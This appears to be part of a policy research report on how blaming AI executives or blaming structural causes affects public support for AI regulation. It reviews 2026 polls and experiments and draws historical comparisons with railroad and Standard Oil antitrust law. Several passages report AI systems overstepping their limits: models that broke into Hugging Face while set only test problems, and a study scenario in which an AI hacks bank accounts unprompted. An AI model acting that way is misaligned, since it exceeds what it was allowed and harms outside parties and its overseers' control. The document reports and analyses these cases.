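In one experiment, some of the politicians read that Business Roundtable, an association of more than 100 chief executives, supported a national register of police misconduct and stricter standards for "no-knock" warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves. Their own support for these measures was the same as that of politicians who had not read this, with an estimated effect of 0.0 on a five-point scale and a margin of error that ruled out anything larger than about 0.18. Reading it raised support by 0.17 among Democrats and lowered it by 0.20 among Republicans,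 though both shifts could be due to chance.

The other experiment asked politicians to imagine that a large company wanted to open a facility in their region and that its chief executive wanted to meet them. Some also read that the executive had been outspoken on social issues, taking positions that most people in their community found objectionable. Reading this lowered their willingness to meet him privately by 1.11 points and to support the project publicly by 1.14 points, again on a five-point scale. Both drops are close to 0.8 SD, several times larger than the effect of any scandal story on voters.

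Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally strongly, and independents reacted less strongly. Among politicians with a good opinion of big business, the score for the private meeting fell from 4.3 to 3.0, close to the 2.8 among colleagues who disliked big business. Even officials who said attracting employers was a priority reacted the same way.

Poliquin and Hou did not test an executive whose views the community shared, so their results don't show whether popular political views help an executive get a meeting as much as unpopular ones hurt. Their executive was also hypothetical and unnamed, and local officials deciding whether to take a meeting are in a very different position from senators writing AI law. Still, the result suggests one way personal controversy could make regulation more likely. If one party's politicians refuse to meet an AI executive, the executive will find it harder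 to persuade them to weaken a bill.

Anger at an executive's politics can also lead lawmakers to retaliate against one company without making any company safer or more honest. In 2022 Florida revoked Disney's special legal status after its chief executive opposed a state education law. In 2018 Georgia's legislature removed a tax break on jet fuel from a bill after Delta Air Lines ended a discount for members of the National Rifle Association.

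### What this implies for Elon Musk

Culpepper and colleagues expect corporate scandals to cross party lines, except those involving politically active chief executives, which may be more like political scandals. They cite research showing that partisans react more strongly to the other side's moral failings, and that left-wing newspapers are more likely to cover right-wing scandals and vice versa.

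Elon Musk is the clearest case among the heads of AI companies. Perez-Truglia and Yusof cite an estimate that he spent $277 million supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. He then took a prominent role in the administration, where he cut spending, and later fell out with Trump in public. Perez-Truglia and Yusof ran their survey in January and March 2024, before Musk endorsed Trump. They found that no single billionaire drove their results, but a repeat today could easily give a different answer for Musk.

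The FTX study is only a rough guide to how people would react to a scandal at Musk's AI company, xAI. Conservatives tend to explain wrongdoing by individual choices, and Bankman-Fried gave money to Democrats, so Republicans had two reasons to blame his character. With Musk, Republicans would again blame the man and see no need for new rules if their general outlook matters more, but they would defend him or blame something else if party loyalty matters more. Democrats, who blamed weak regulation for FTX more often than they blamed executives' moral failings, might be much more inclined to blame Musk's character than they were to blame Bankman-Fried's. Nobody has tested whether they would then want fewer rules for AI, or the same rules and a punishment for Musk as well.

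The Grok scandal of January 2026 provides limited evidence. While the undressed images were in the news, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes made of them without their consent. Musk's party ties did not stop Republican senators from supporting this related bill. But the Senate had also unanimously passed an earlier version in July 2024, and the bill targets people who make or share such images, so a senator could support it without opposing Musk. A bill that imposed safety tests on xAI would have been a better test of loyalty.

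Musk is also no longer the only AI executive with a political label. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025. That October, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. If Democrats come to associate reckless AI with Musk and Republicans come to associate AI regulation with Dario Amodei, a story about either man could lead readers to answer a question about testing according to their party. An article about "a leading AI company" would avoid that problem, though it would probably attract fewer readers.

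Attitudes to an executive could also work in the other direction when he asks for regulation. In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Earlier research by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, which Poliquin and Hou cite, found that a statement from Apple's Tim Cook reduced public support for an Indiana law on religious freedom, while a chief executive's statement in favour of climate action had no effect. A famous executive's endorsement may therefore win support on some issues, but it is unreliable.

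Musk has another advantage over Bankman-Fried because he owns X, where much of the argument about him takes place. According to Prospect, Culpepper and Lee concede in their book that billionaires "can now sow immediate doubt" about scandals that would once have restrained them. Prospect also asks whether corporate scandals can still unite public opinion, since the book's most persuasive examples are at least ten years old. The Facebook experiment, in which left and right reacted alike in 2023, suggests they can. But its participants all read one article in a survey, and none saw Facebook's reply.

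## What does the public think of AI, its leaders and its regulation?

Most Americans now want AI to be regulated, so a story can win new supporters only among the minority who don't. Far fewer treat AI as a priority, so a story has more room to change how much people care about it.

### Support for regulation

Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, University of Pennsylvania researchers surveyed 1,320 American adults about government regulation of AI. 68% said the government had regulated AI too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, 76% of 2,980 adults surveyed thought the government was doing too little (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). That month Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked whether people wanted more or less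 regulation, and 66% wanted more while 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, ran the poll from September 24 to 28.

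| Poll (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |

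Majorities of both parties gave the cautious answer every time, though Democrats were 13 to 22 points more likely to give it. In late 2024, however, more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (45%) had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The change may have something to do with the Republican president's support for the industry since then. If opinions can follow the White House that quickly, AI is still a fairly hard issue for many people.

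The size of the majority for regulation depends on the question. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. Of these, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 13% said it was and 13% gave no opinion. Only 1% were unsure in the Annenberg survey, which offered "about the right amount" as an answer, and some people without a firm view probably chose it. In August, Rutgers asked a question that set risk against innovation, and 59% wanted strict regulation while 25% wanted minimal regulation.

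Support has also risen, but slowly. Quinnipiac's figure was 69% in April 2025, and Navigator's rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Annenberg's rose by 2.5 points between the spring and summer of 2026, which could be due to chance.

These levels of support limit how much any framing can add. In the Annenberg survey, support could rise by at most 20 points among Democrats and 42 points among Republicans. This is one reason to expect stories about AI to move Republicans more than Democrats, as the article about FTX did.

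Yes-or-no questions can understate how much opinion could still shift, because people who already support a policy can come to support it more strongly. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Half of those people supported it strongly and half only somewhat. Much of the visible change in the Facebook experiment was an increase in strong support. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That increase matters if scandal stories work mainly by making people angry, although some of the easiest people to anger may already be angry.

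### Trust in companies and executives

Pollsters ask about trust in AI companies less directly. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. The 71% included most Republicans and most daily users of AI. People who distrusted the companies were more likely to want regulation, but the survey can't show that distrust was the cause.

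Quinnipiac found that 76% of adults thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%. The questions about openness and trust covered all businesses that use AI, not only AI developers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did.

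The most detailed poll on named executives covers only Americans aged 18 to 34. In August 2026 CNBC and the pollster Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 of them, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella ranked highest, at 35%. Sam Altman had 31%, Elon Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg 29% and Dario Amodei 24%. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company that works for the military and immigration authorities, ranked lowest, at 19%.

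Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg have very different reputations and politics, yet they scored within two points of one another. Young people may be judging AI executives as a group, or judging the industry through them, which would fit Culpepper's view that people who are angry at a system direct that anger at its representatives. Neither TechSpot nor *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) breaks down the scores by party. A breakdown might show more difference, since Democrats and Republicans could distrust Musk and Amodei to different degrees and still produce similar averages.

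Amodei's score may be low more because people don't know him than because they dislike him. Wilkins reports that 69% distrusted Altman, 70% Musk, 71% Zuckerberg and 81% Karp. For each of these four, the trust and distrust figures add up to 100%, so people who had never heard of an executive apparently couldn't say so. Someone who doesn't know who Amodei is might reasonably say that they don't trust him.

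People can distrust an executive and still take his warnings seriously. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in May, quoted Musk on the dangers of AI. The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. The poll apparently had no comparison group that read the same words without his name. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed voters quotations about AI from prominent people, with the names removed so that feelings about the speakers would not affect the answers. Measuring how much the name matters would require randomly giving some people the name and others only the words, which neither survey did.

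### AI among voters' priorities

Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The October share was about the same as for crime and taxes, but far below inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

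Over the same ten months, support for more regulation rose by six points, while the share who made AI a priority rose by 14 points. Most of the 14-point rise came after OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the breach, and the incidents other companies disclosed soon afterwards, led more people to prioritize AI, though the midterm campaign and news about jobs could also have contributed.

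Sixty-six percent of Americans want more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among their top five issues, so at least 45% want more regulation without ranking AI that highly. A legislator who ignores these people's wishes on AI may lose few of their votes. A framing that changed nobody's mind about regulation could still affect the law by making AI a higher priority for some of them.

Voters rate AI as much more important when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important that 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. Respondents can call a plan important without putting it ahead of anything else, so the ranking of issues is the better guide to political pressure.

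Neither party has persuaded most people that it should handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center argued after its spring survey that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach. A party that succeeded might also divide opinion on AI along party lines, as happened with climate change.

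### What kind of rule people want

If most people already want regulation, framing might have more effect on which rules they choose than on whether they want any. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the CNBC poll of young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body and 8% wanted no regulation.

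In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, a third of adults didn't know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. They could be open to whatever solution a story suggests.

All the remedies in these polls are structural. A person who wants an independent regulator may also want to see Altman fined or jailed, but respondents had no way to say so. The polls therefore can't show whether personalized stories divert support towards punishment.

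### The race with China

Many structural accounts of AI risk stress competition between companies, which makes industry-wide rules look like the obvious remedy. Competition between countries can instead make regulation look harmful. Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

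Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans from June 22 to 28 and found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. By party, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, RAND researchers concluded from ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 that public opinion broadly matched the White House's picture of a race for dominance.

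When pollsters ask people to choose between caution on AI and a lead over China, they tend to choose caution. Swartz reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters, taken from April 3 to 7, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean giving up the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for a coalition of artists' organisations, in which guardrails were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition wants protection from AI companies, so its poll deserves more scepticism than the others. These results do not conflict with RAND's, because someone can value the lead but value safety more.

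These polls asked everyone the same questions, so they don't show how a story about the race affects opinion. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports an experiment that tested messages about an arms race with China. Its lesson for communicators was that explaining the danger of such a race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. A structural story that only describes everyone as racing leaves readers to decide whether to slow the race or win it, and Republicans seem more likely than Democrats to want to win it.

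### Which harms people respond to

Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages about AI risk in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each participant saw each message about three times.

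Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children did well most consistently across different wordings. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

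The test varied the harm and the style of the message but not who or what was blamed, so it doesn't show whether campaigners should blame Altman or competition for lost jobs. It also had no control group that answered questions about regulation without reading a message, so it measures only how the messages compare with one another. Even the lowest-ranked message might have raised support, or the highest-ranked one might have had little effect.

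In the same project's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected AI's threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In Iyengar's terms, they assigned themselves responsibility for treatment. This is a reason to be careful with the winning theme, because a story about one worker who lost a job to AI could reinforce that tendency, while a story about why companies are replacing workers might counter it.

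Existential risk may also have become easier to take seriously since that test. Engagious (2026) tested messages in August 2026 with focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The plan was to start with everyday concerns, move on to catastrophic risks and then propose regulation. But participants found catastrophic risks plausible only after hearing about an actual case, and the Hugging Face breach made a real difference. The breach also reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the second version of the script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That version introduced the breach and the acknowledgement together, so the breach may not explain the whole effect.

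A long discussion can have a larger effect, at least on willing listeners. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people who attended a debate at Harvard in March. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The audience was unusual, since its members chose to attend a debate about human extinction and their estimates were already high.

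In Navigator's October 2026 poll, 44% of people chose a category that combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity as one of their top two worries, while 35% chose the economy and job losses. Most of those in the first group may have been thinking of scams rather than extinction. But an account of a security breach could address both worries, unlike an abstract warning about extinction.

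### Experiments on AI messages

No published experiment seems to compare stories that blame an AI harm on a named executive with stories that blame the same harm on competition or weak law. Other experiments have varied the outlook, the messenger and the possible culprits, and their results give some idea of what such a comparison might find.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI. The optimistic one promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In a control group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

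| Statement | Wanted any intervention (points) | Mentioned job losses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

So support could still rise from a high starting point. The pessimistic statement persuaded almost a fifth of the 36% who would otherwise not have asked for intervention (6.7 ÷ 36). If a story about AI risk persuaded the same share of the 32% of Americans who did not say "too little" in the Annenberg survey, support would rise by about six points. A story half as persuasive would raise it by about three. An experiment would need roughly 3,500 readers for each story to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two, so high support makes it hard to find out which framing works better.

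The statements had less effect on which policies people preferred. Participants chose their preferred policy from nine options, and all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts. The pessimistic statement led to more demand for a tax on robots than the optimistic one. If optimistic and pessimistic statements lead to such similar preferences, changing whom a statement blames might not change people's choices much either. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered that June, has separate measures for AI regulation, redistribution and taxes on capital, so its results could test whether the pattern is general.

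Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on the website Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three percentage points less willing to sign one. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign and about 3% did. These results would have given politicians little reason to campaign on AI in 2024, though the sharp rise in its priority since then may have changed that.

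None of the statements came from a real politician, because the researchers wanted to keep readers from thinking of existing leaders. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did vary the source in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average support for regulating AI companies was 41.65. The negative texts raised support by 5.4 points. The positive texts lowered it by 4.2, though that drop could be due to chance. The choice of source made almost no difference, but neither source provokes the kind of loyalty or dislike that Musk does, so the result is weak evidence about famous messengers.

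Experiments on AI harms let people blame the machine itself, which was not an option in cases involving banks and retailers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. Participants blamed the AI far more than the user, with average ratings of 78 and 45. The scenario closely resembles the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI had asked its models to solve test problems, not to break into another company.

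A story that focuses on models that "went rogue" might therefore draw blame away from both Altman and competition. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment consistent with this. When descriptions of real AI failures included a moral violation, people attributed more wrongdoing to the AI but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The study also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure. Executives could avoid blame whether people blame the AI or its operator.

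These experiments give participants a short list of parties to blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for instance, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. Such results can't show how many people mainly blame the chief executive or a lack of regulation, because those answers aren't offered.

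## Did attacks on railroad and oil magnates produce the laws that bound them?

Between 1887 and 1914, the American public was angry at famous businessmen, and newspapers and magazines attacked railroad and oil magnates by name. In the same years, Congress and the Supreme Court created much of the law that still restrains large companies, including the antitrust laws that the government has since used against Big Tech.

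| Measure | Whom the public blamed | Main grievance | What the measure did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Jay Gould, William Vanderbilt | Unequal freight rates | Banned unfair rates, created a federal commission, set fines for officers |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | The trusts, especially John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil | Monopoly | Banned monopolizing and restraint of trade, with fines or prison |
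| Elkins Act, 1903 | Railroads and favoured shippers such as Standard Oil | Secret rebates | Made companies liable for rebates, abolished prison for them |
| Northern Securities ruling, 1904 | J. P. Morgan, James J. Hill, Edward Harriman | Common control of rival railroads | Dissolved the company |
| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Railroads and Standard Oil | High freight rates | Let the commission cap rates, restored prison for rebates |
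| Standard Oil ruling, 1911 | Rockefeller | Monopoly in oil | Split the company into 34 |
| Clayton and FTC Acts, 1914 | Morgan and the "money trust" | Bankers' hold over industry, vague antitrust law | Restricted mergers and shared directors, created the Federal Trade Commission |

All these measures changed the conditions companies faced. They dealt with individuals mainly through penalties, which Congress raised and lowered, but these changes did not closely match shifts in public anger.

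### The railroad law came before the muckrakers

Muckraking was the exposure of business and political wrongdoing in national magazines. Klein (2019), in *‘Single out the rascals for distinction from their fellows’*, notes that historians typically trace it to January 1903. The Interstate Commerce Act was passed sixteen years earlier, in 1887, and the main grievance behind it was freight rates. Railroads often charged more for a short route where they had no competitor than for a much longer trip between big cities where rival lines competed. Large shippers got secret rebates, and railroads formed pools to share out traffic and keep prices up.

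The public already saw some railroad magnates as villains, including Gould, a financier who controlled several railroads in the South-west, and Vanderbilt, who ran the New York Central and told reporters in 1882, "The public be damned." But the House had been voting on railroad regulation since 1874, so Vanderbilt's remark can't have started the campaign for it.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, tested what explained the House votes on railroad regulation. They placed each member on a map based on his votes on all issues. The map's main axis ran roughly from hostility towards large corporations to support for them. On July 30, 1886, the House voted 134 to 104 for a strict railroad bill by John Reagan of Texas over a milder Senate bill. Members' places on the map correctly predicted 92% of those votes, compared with 81% for measures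 of each district's economic stake in the railroads and 56% for guessing that everyone voted with the majority.

Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan by 57 to 4, which decided the outcome. Poole and Rosenthal point out that Northern investors had increasingly taken over Southern railroads. Gould controlled some of the main lines in Reagan's Texas, so Southerners may also have resented him personally, but the votes alone can't show that.

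The 1878 votes fit the map poorly, but most of the December 1884 votes fit it closely. Railroad regulation began as a hard issue, but members came to take much the same sides on it as they did on the currency. By then a story about Gould could hardly have changed many votes in the House, though it might have influenced who was elected.

In October 1886 the Supreme Court barred states from regulating railroad traffic that crossed their borders, and many accounts credit that ruling for the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Poole and Rosenthal think Congress was already certain to pass some kind of law. The Act banned pools and rebates, restricted higher charges for shorter trips, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Because people doubted that the federal government had the power to act, the approach was "tentative and experimental", according to a description quoted in Gordon's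 *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*.

The Sherman Act of 1890 passed with one vote against it in the Senate and none in the House. Anger at the trusts, which put competing companies under one control, made it hard to vote no. But many members may also have expected the law to do little, and for a decade it did little. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trust that controlled about 98% of American sugar refining. The government had more success using it against striking railroad workers.

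### Did the railroads want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that the railroads wanted federal regulation. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and state legislatures were passing laws the railroads disliked. A friendly federal commission could solve both problems. If Kolko was right, anger at Gould and Vanderbilt only gave political cover to a law the railroads wanted, much as the crypto industry wanted the GENIUS Act.

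The 1887 votes are hard to reconcile with this view. The Act banned pools, which the railroads wanted to keep. Poole and Rosenthal found that members from places where railroads earned high returns were less likely to vote for the final bill. They also found that the bill's core supporters were Southerners, whose broad support Kolko did not discuss.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 combined many of the fixed rules that shippers wanted courts to enforce with the commission that railroads preferred. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, explain such bargains by the strength of each interest in the relevant committees and in both chambers. In a related study of railroad stock prices, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, they concluded that the public-interest and private-interest accounts of the Interstate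 Commerce Commission complement each other.

Organized shippers had their own reasons to act, whether or not anyone vilified the magnates in print. The historian Gerald Nash traced an early version of Reagan's bill to independent oil producers in Pennsylvania, who were losing business because of Standard Oil's rebates. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) gives more weight to farmers, who often had the advantage over the railroads.

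Kolko's argument fits the Elkins Act better. Rebates cost the railroads money, because shippers as large as Standard Oil could demand them, and the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad supported a ban. *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s First Term (1901-1905)* (2014), a post on the history blog dwkcommentaries, reports that the Justice Department prepared the bill in early 1903. A later post, *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s Second Term*, reports that by late 1904 critics were complaining that the Act had reduced rebates but had helped the railroads fix prices, and that shippers were paying no less than before.

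The Elkins Act also moved punishment away from individuals. The 1887 law had fined a railroad's officers and agents but not the corporation, and in 1889 Congress had added prison terms of up to two years for some offences. The Elkins Act made the corporation liable and abolished the prison terms, partly because witnesses were reluctant to testify against colleagues who might go to prison. In 1907 a judge used the Act to fine a Standard Oil subsidiary $29 million, though an appeal court overturned the fine.

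Shippers' disappointment with the Elkins Act led to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which allowed the ICC to set maximum rates. The act also put oil pipelines, most of which belonged to Standard Oil, under the ICC and restored the prison terms for rebates. Most railroads fought the bill. President Theodore Roosevelt feared that one amendment might be unconstitutional and endanger the whole bill, and in a letter to Senator Knute Nelson he voiced suspicion of the "railway Senators" who supported the amendment.

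By the end of 1906 Roosevelt was saying that the Act had "amusingly falsified" predictions that it would ruin the railroads, according to dwkcommentaries' *Reactions to the Hepburn Act Regarding Railroads’ Freight Rates, July-December 1906*. The historian Albro Martin later argued that the ICC held rates so low in the following years that the railroads could not raise enough capital. Whether or not the Act hurt the railroads, Kolko's account does not explain it well, because an industry that controlled its regulator would have got higher rates.

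### Rockefeller's telegrams

In February 1903 Roosevelt used a magnate's name to help a bill through Congress. An official report from that year, in the National Library of New Zealand, lists the three measures he was backing as a ban on rebates, faster hearings for antitrust suits, and a new Department of Commerce and Labor. The department would have a Commissioner of Corporations who could investigate companies. Roosevelt thought the House had given the department too little power, so he asked his attorney general, Philander Knox, to write an amendment for Nelson to introduce, according to a summary of another letter from Roosevelt to Nelson.

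Then six senators declared that Rockefeller had telegraphed them that antitrust bills must be stopped. They intended to use the telegrams against the trusts, according to *Anti-Trust Legislation* (1903), a cable in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. A week later the *Press* reported, in *Methods of Trust Magnates* (1903), that Roosevelt had given the story to the Associated Press.

Congress created the department within days and included Nelson's amendment. Roosevelt had both a culprit and a finished proposal, the combination that some expect to work best. But senators had received all three of his bills well, so the bills might have passed anyway. A more drastic antitrust bill by Charles Littlefield of Maine, which the House had just passed, died in the Senate despite the story. Rockefeller had also stopped running Standard Oil several years earlier and left it to John Archbold, whom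 few Americans could have named.

Roosevelt attacked J. P. Morgan through the courts. Morgan, Hill and Harriman had fought over the railroads of the north-west until their share buying set off a panic in 1901. They then settled the fight by putting the competing lines into one holding company, Northern Securities. In February 1902 Roosevelt announced a suit to dissolve it under the Sherman Act. Morgan went to the White House and suggested that his man and the attorney general could "fix it up".

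In March 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Northern Securities by five votes to four. It applied the Sherman Act, which Congress had passed in 1890, but Roosevelt was newly willing to use that law against a banker as famous as Morgan. The remedy left the individuals alone, and Hill went on running both of the main railroads. According to dwkcommentaries' *Theodore Roosevelt’s 1904 Election as U.S. President*, Roosevelt campaigned that year on the suit and on the 1903 laws. Morgan gave his campaign $150,000.

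### Tarbell on the company and on the man

Ida Tarbell wrote about Standard Oil twice for *McClure's Magazine*, once about its methods and once about Rockefeller's character. Her work is about as close as the period comes to a comparison of structural and personalized framing, because the writer, the magazine and the subject were the same.

*McClure's* wanted to explain the trusts through a typical one, according to Allegheny College's *The Rise of McClure's*, and ran its series on Standard Oil's methods from November 1902 to October 1904. Tarbell (1905) wrote in *The History of the Standard Oil Company* that the editors chose the company as "the most perfectly developed trust in existence". The series therefore used one case to describe a general process, so it does not fit easily into Iyengar's division between episodic and thematic news.

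According to Klein, Tarbell drew on thousands of pages of state and federal investigations and court records, interviewed the Standard Oil executive Henry Rogers, and hired an independent lawyer to check the legal cases. Her account centred on railroad rebates. In a passage that the National Humanities Center reprints in *On The Standard Oil Company*, she wrote that Rockefeller had obtained rebates for fifteen years and for part of that time had also collected payments on oil that his rivals shipped.

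Tarbell also explained that Rockefeller sought rebates because he knew that "if he did not get rebates, somebody else would," a view many men shared. AI companies make almost the same argument about safety and their rivals. Tarbell accepted that Rockefeller reasoned this way but still condemned what he did, because the railroads were public carriers and the law forbade them to favour one customer.

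Scholars disagree about how neutral Tarbell was. Klein considers her series on Standard Oil restrained and fair, and cites an article she devoted almost entirely to the company's strengths as a business. Allegheny College points out that the company had bankrupted her father, and describes a tone of disgust behind a façade of objectivity.

The character study appeared in July and August 1905. Tarbell called Rockefeller "the oldest man in the world—a living mummy" and treated his face as evidence of his greed. Klein reports that she found the task "repugnant" but felt she had to do it. In the article, she defended it by arguing that a man with Rockefeller's great influence over American religious and intellectual life "cannot be allowed to live in the dark." People who want more scrutiny of Altman or Zuckerberg reason in much the same way.

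American Heritage's *Gentlewoman and Robber Baron* credits Ida Tarbell's series on Standard Oil with influencing state legislatures, the White House and eventually the Supreme Court. But federal action against large corporations was already under way when the series began. Roosevelt had been calling for federal regulation of them since 1901, and he announced the Northern Securities suit nine months before the first instalment. *McClure's* had published only four instalments when Congress passed the Elkins Act in February 1903.

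The series had more opportunity to influence the case against Standard Oil. In February 1905 the House asked Roosevelt's new Bureau of Corporations to investigate the oil industry. In May 1906 the bureau reported that Standard Oil still enjoyed secret freight rates, and that November the government sued. The House acted five months before the character study of Rockefeller appeared, so the study can't have started the investigation, though it may have made the suit more popular. Tarbell's articles on the company's methods could have influenced the House, but so could the complaints of Kansas oil producers, who were fighting Standard Oil at the time. Several official inquiries had also exposed the rebates long before Tarbell did, and she relied on them.

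The government named Rockefeller and six other men as defendants alongside the companies, but it asked for a break-up. In 1911 the Supreme Court agreed and split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Shareholders received stock in each of them, and the stock soared. Readers who had wanted the trust dismantled got their wish, but Rockefeller, whom others had wanted punished, became far richer.

### Exposing rascals and exposing systems

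Roosevelt's April 1906 speech attached the word "muckrake" to this kind of journalism. He wanted writers to expose corrupt politicians and businessmen, but he complained that if they portrayed everyone as corrupt, nobody could tell who really was. Klein thinks his unnamed target was David Graham Phillips, whose series "Treason of the Senate" was then attacking 21 senators by name. Eighteen were Republicans like Roosevelt, including his ally Chauncey Depew.

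Klein sorts the muckrakers into four types by method and tone. The table's last column adds whether their best-known work mainly exposed people or systems.

| Type | Examples | Manner | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Ida Tarbell, Ray Stannard Baker | Several sides, documents, restraint | Systems, such as rebates and labour conflict |
| Prosecutorial | Louis Brandeis, Mark Sullivan | Evidence for one side only | Both, such as Morgan and the banks' grip on industry |
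| Yellow | David Graham Phillips, Thomas Lawson | Ridicule and exaggeration | People, such as the 21 senators |
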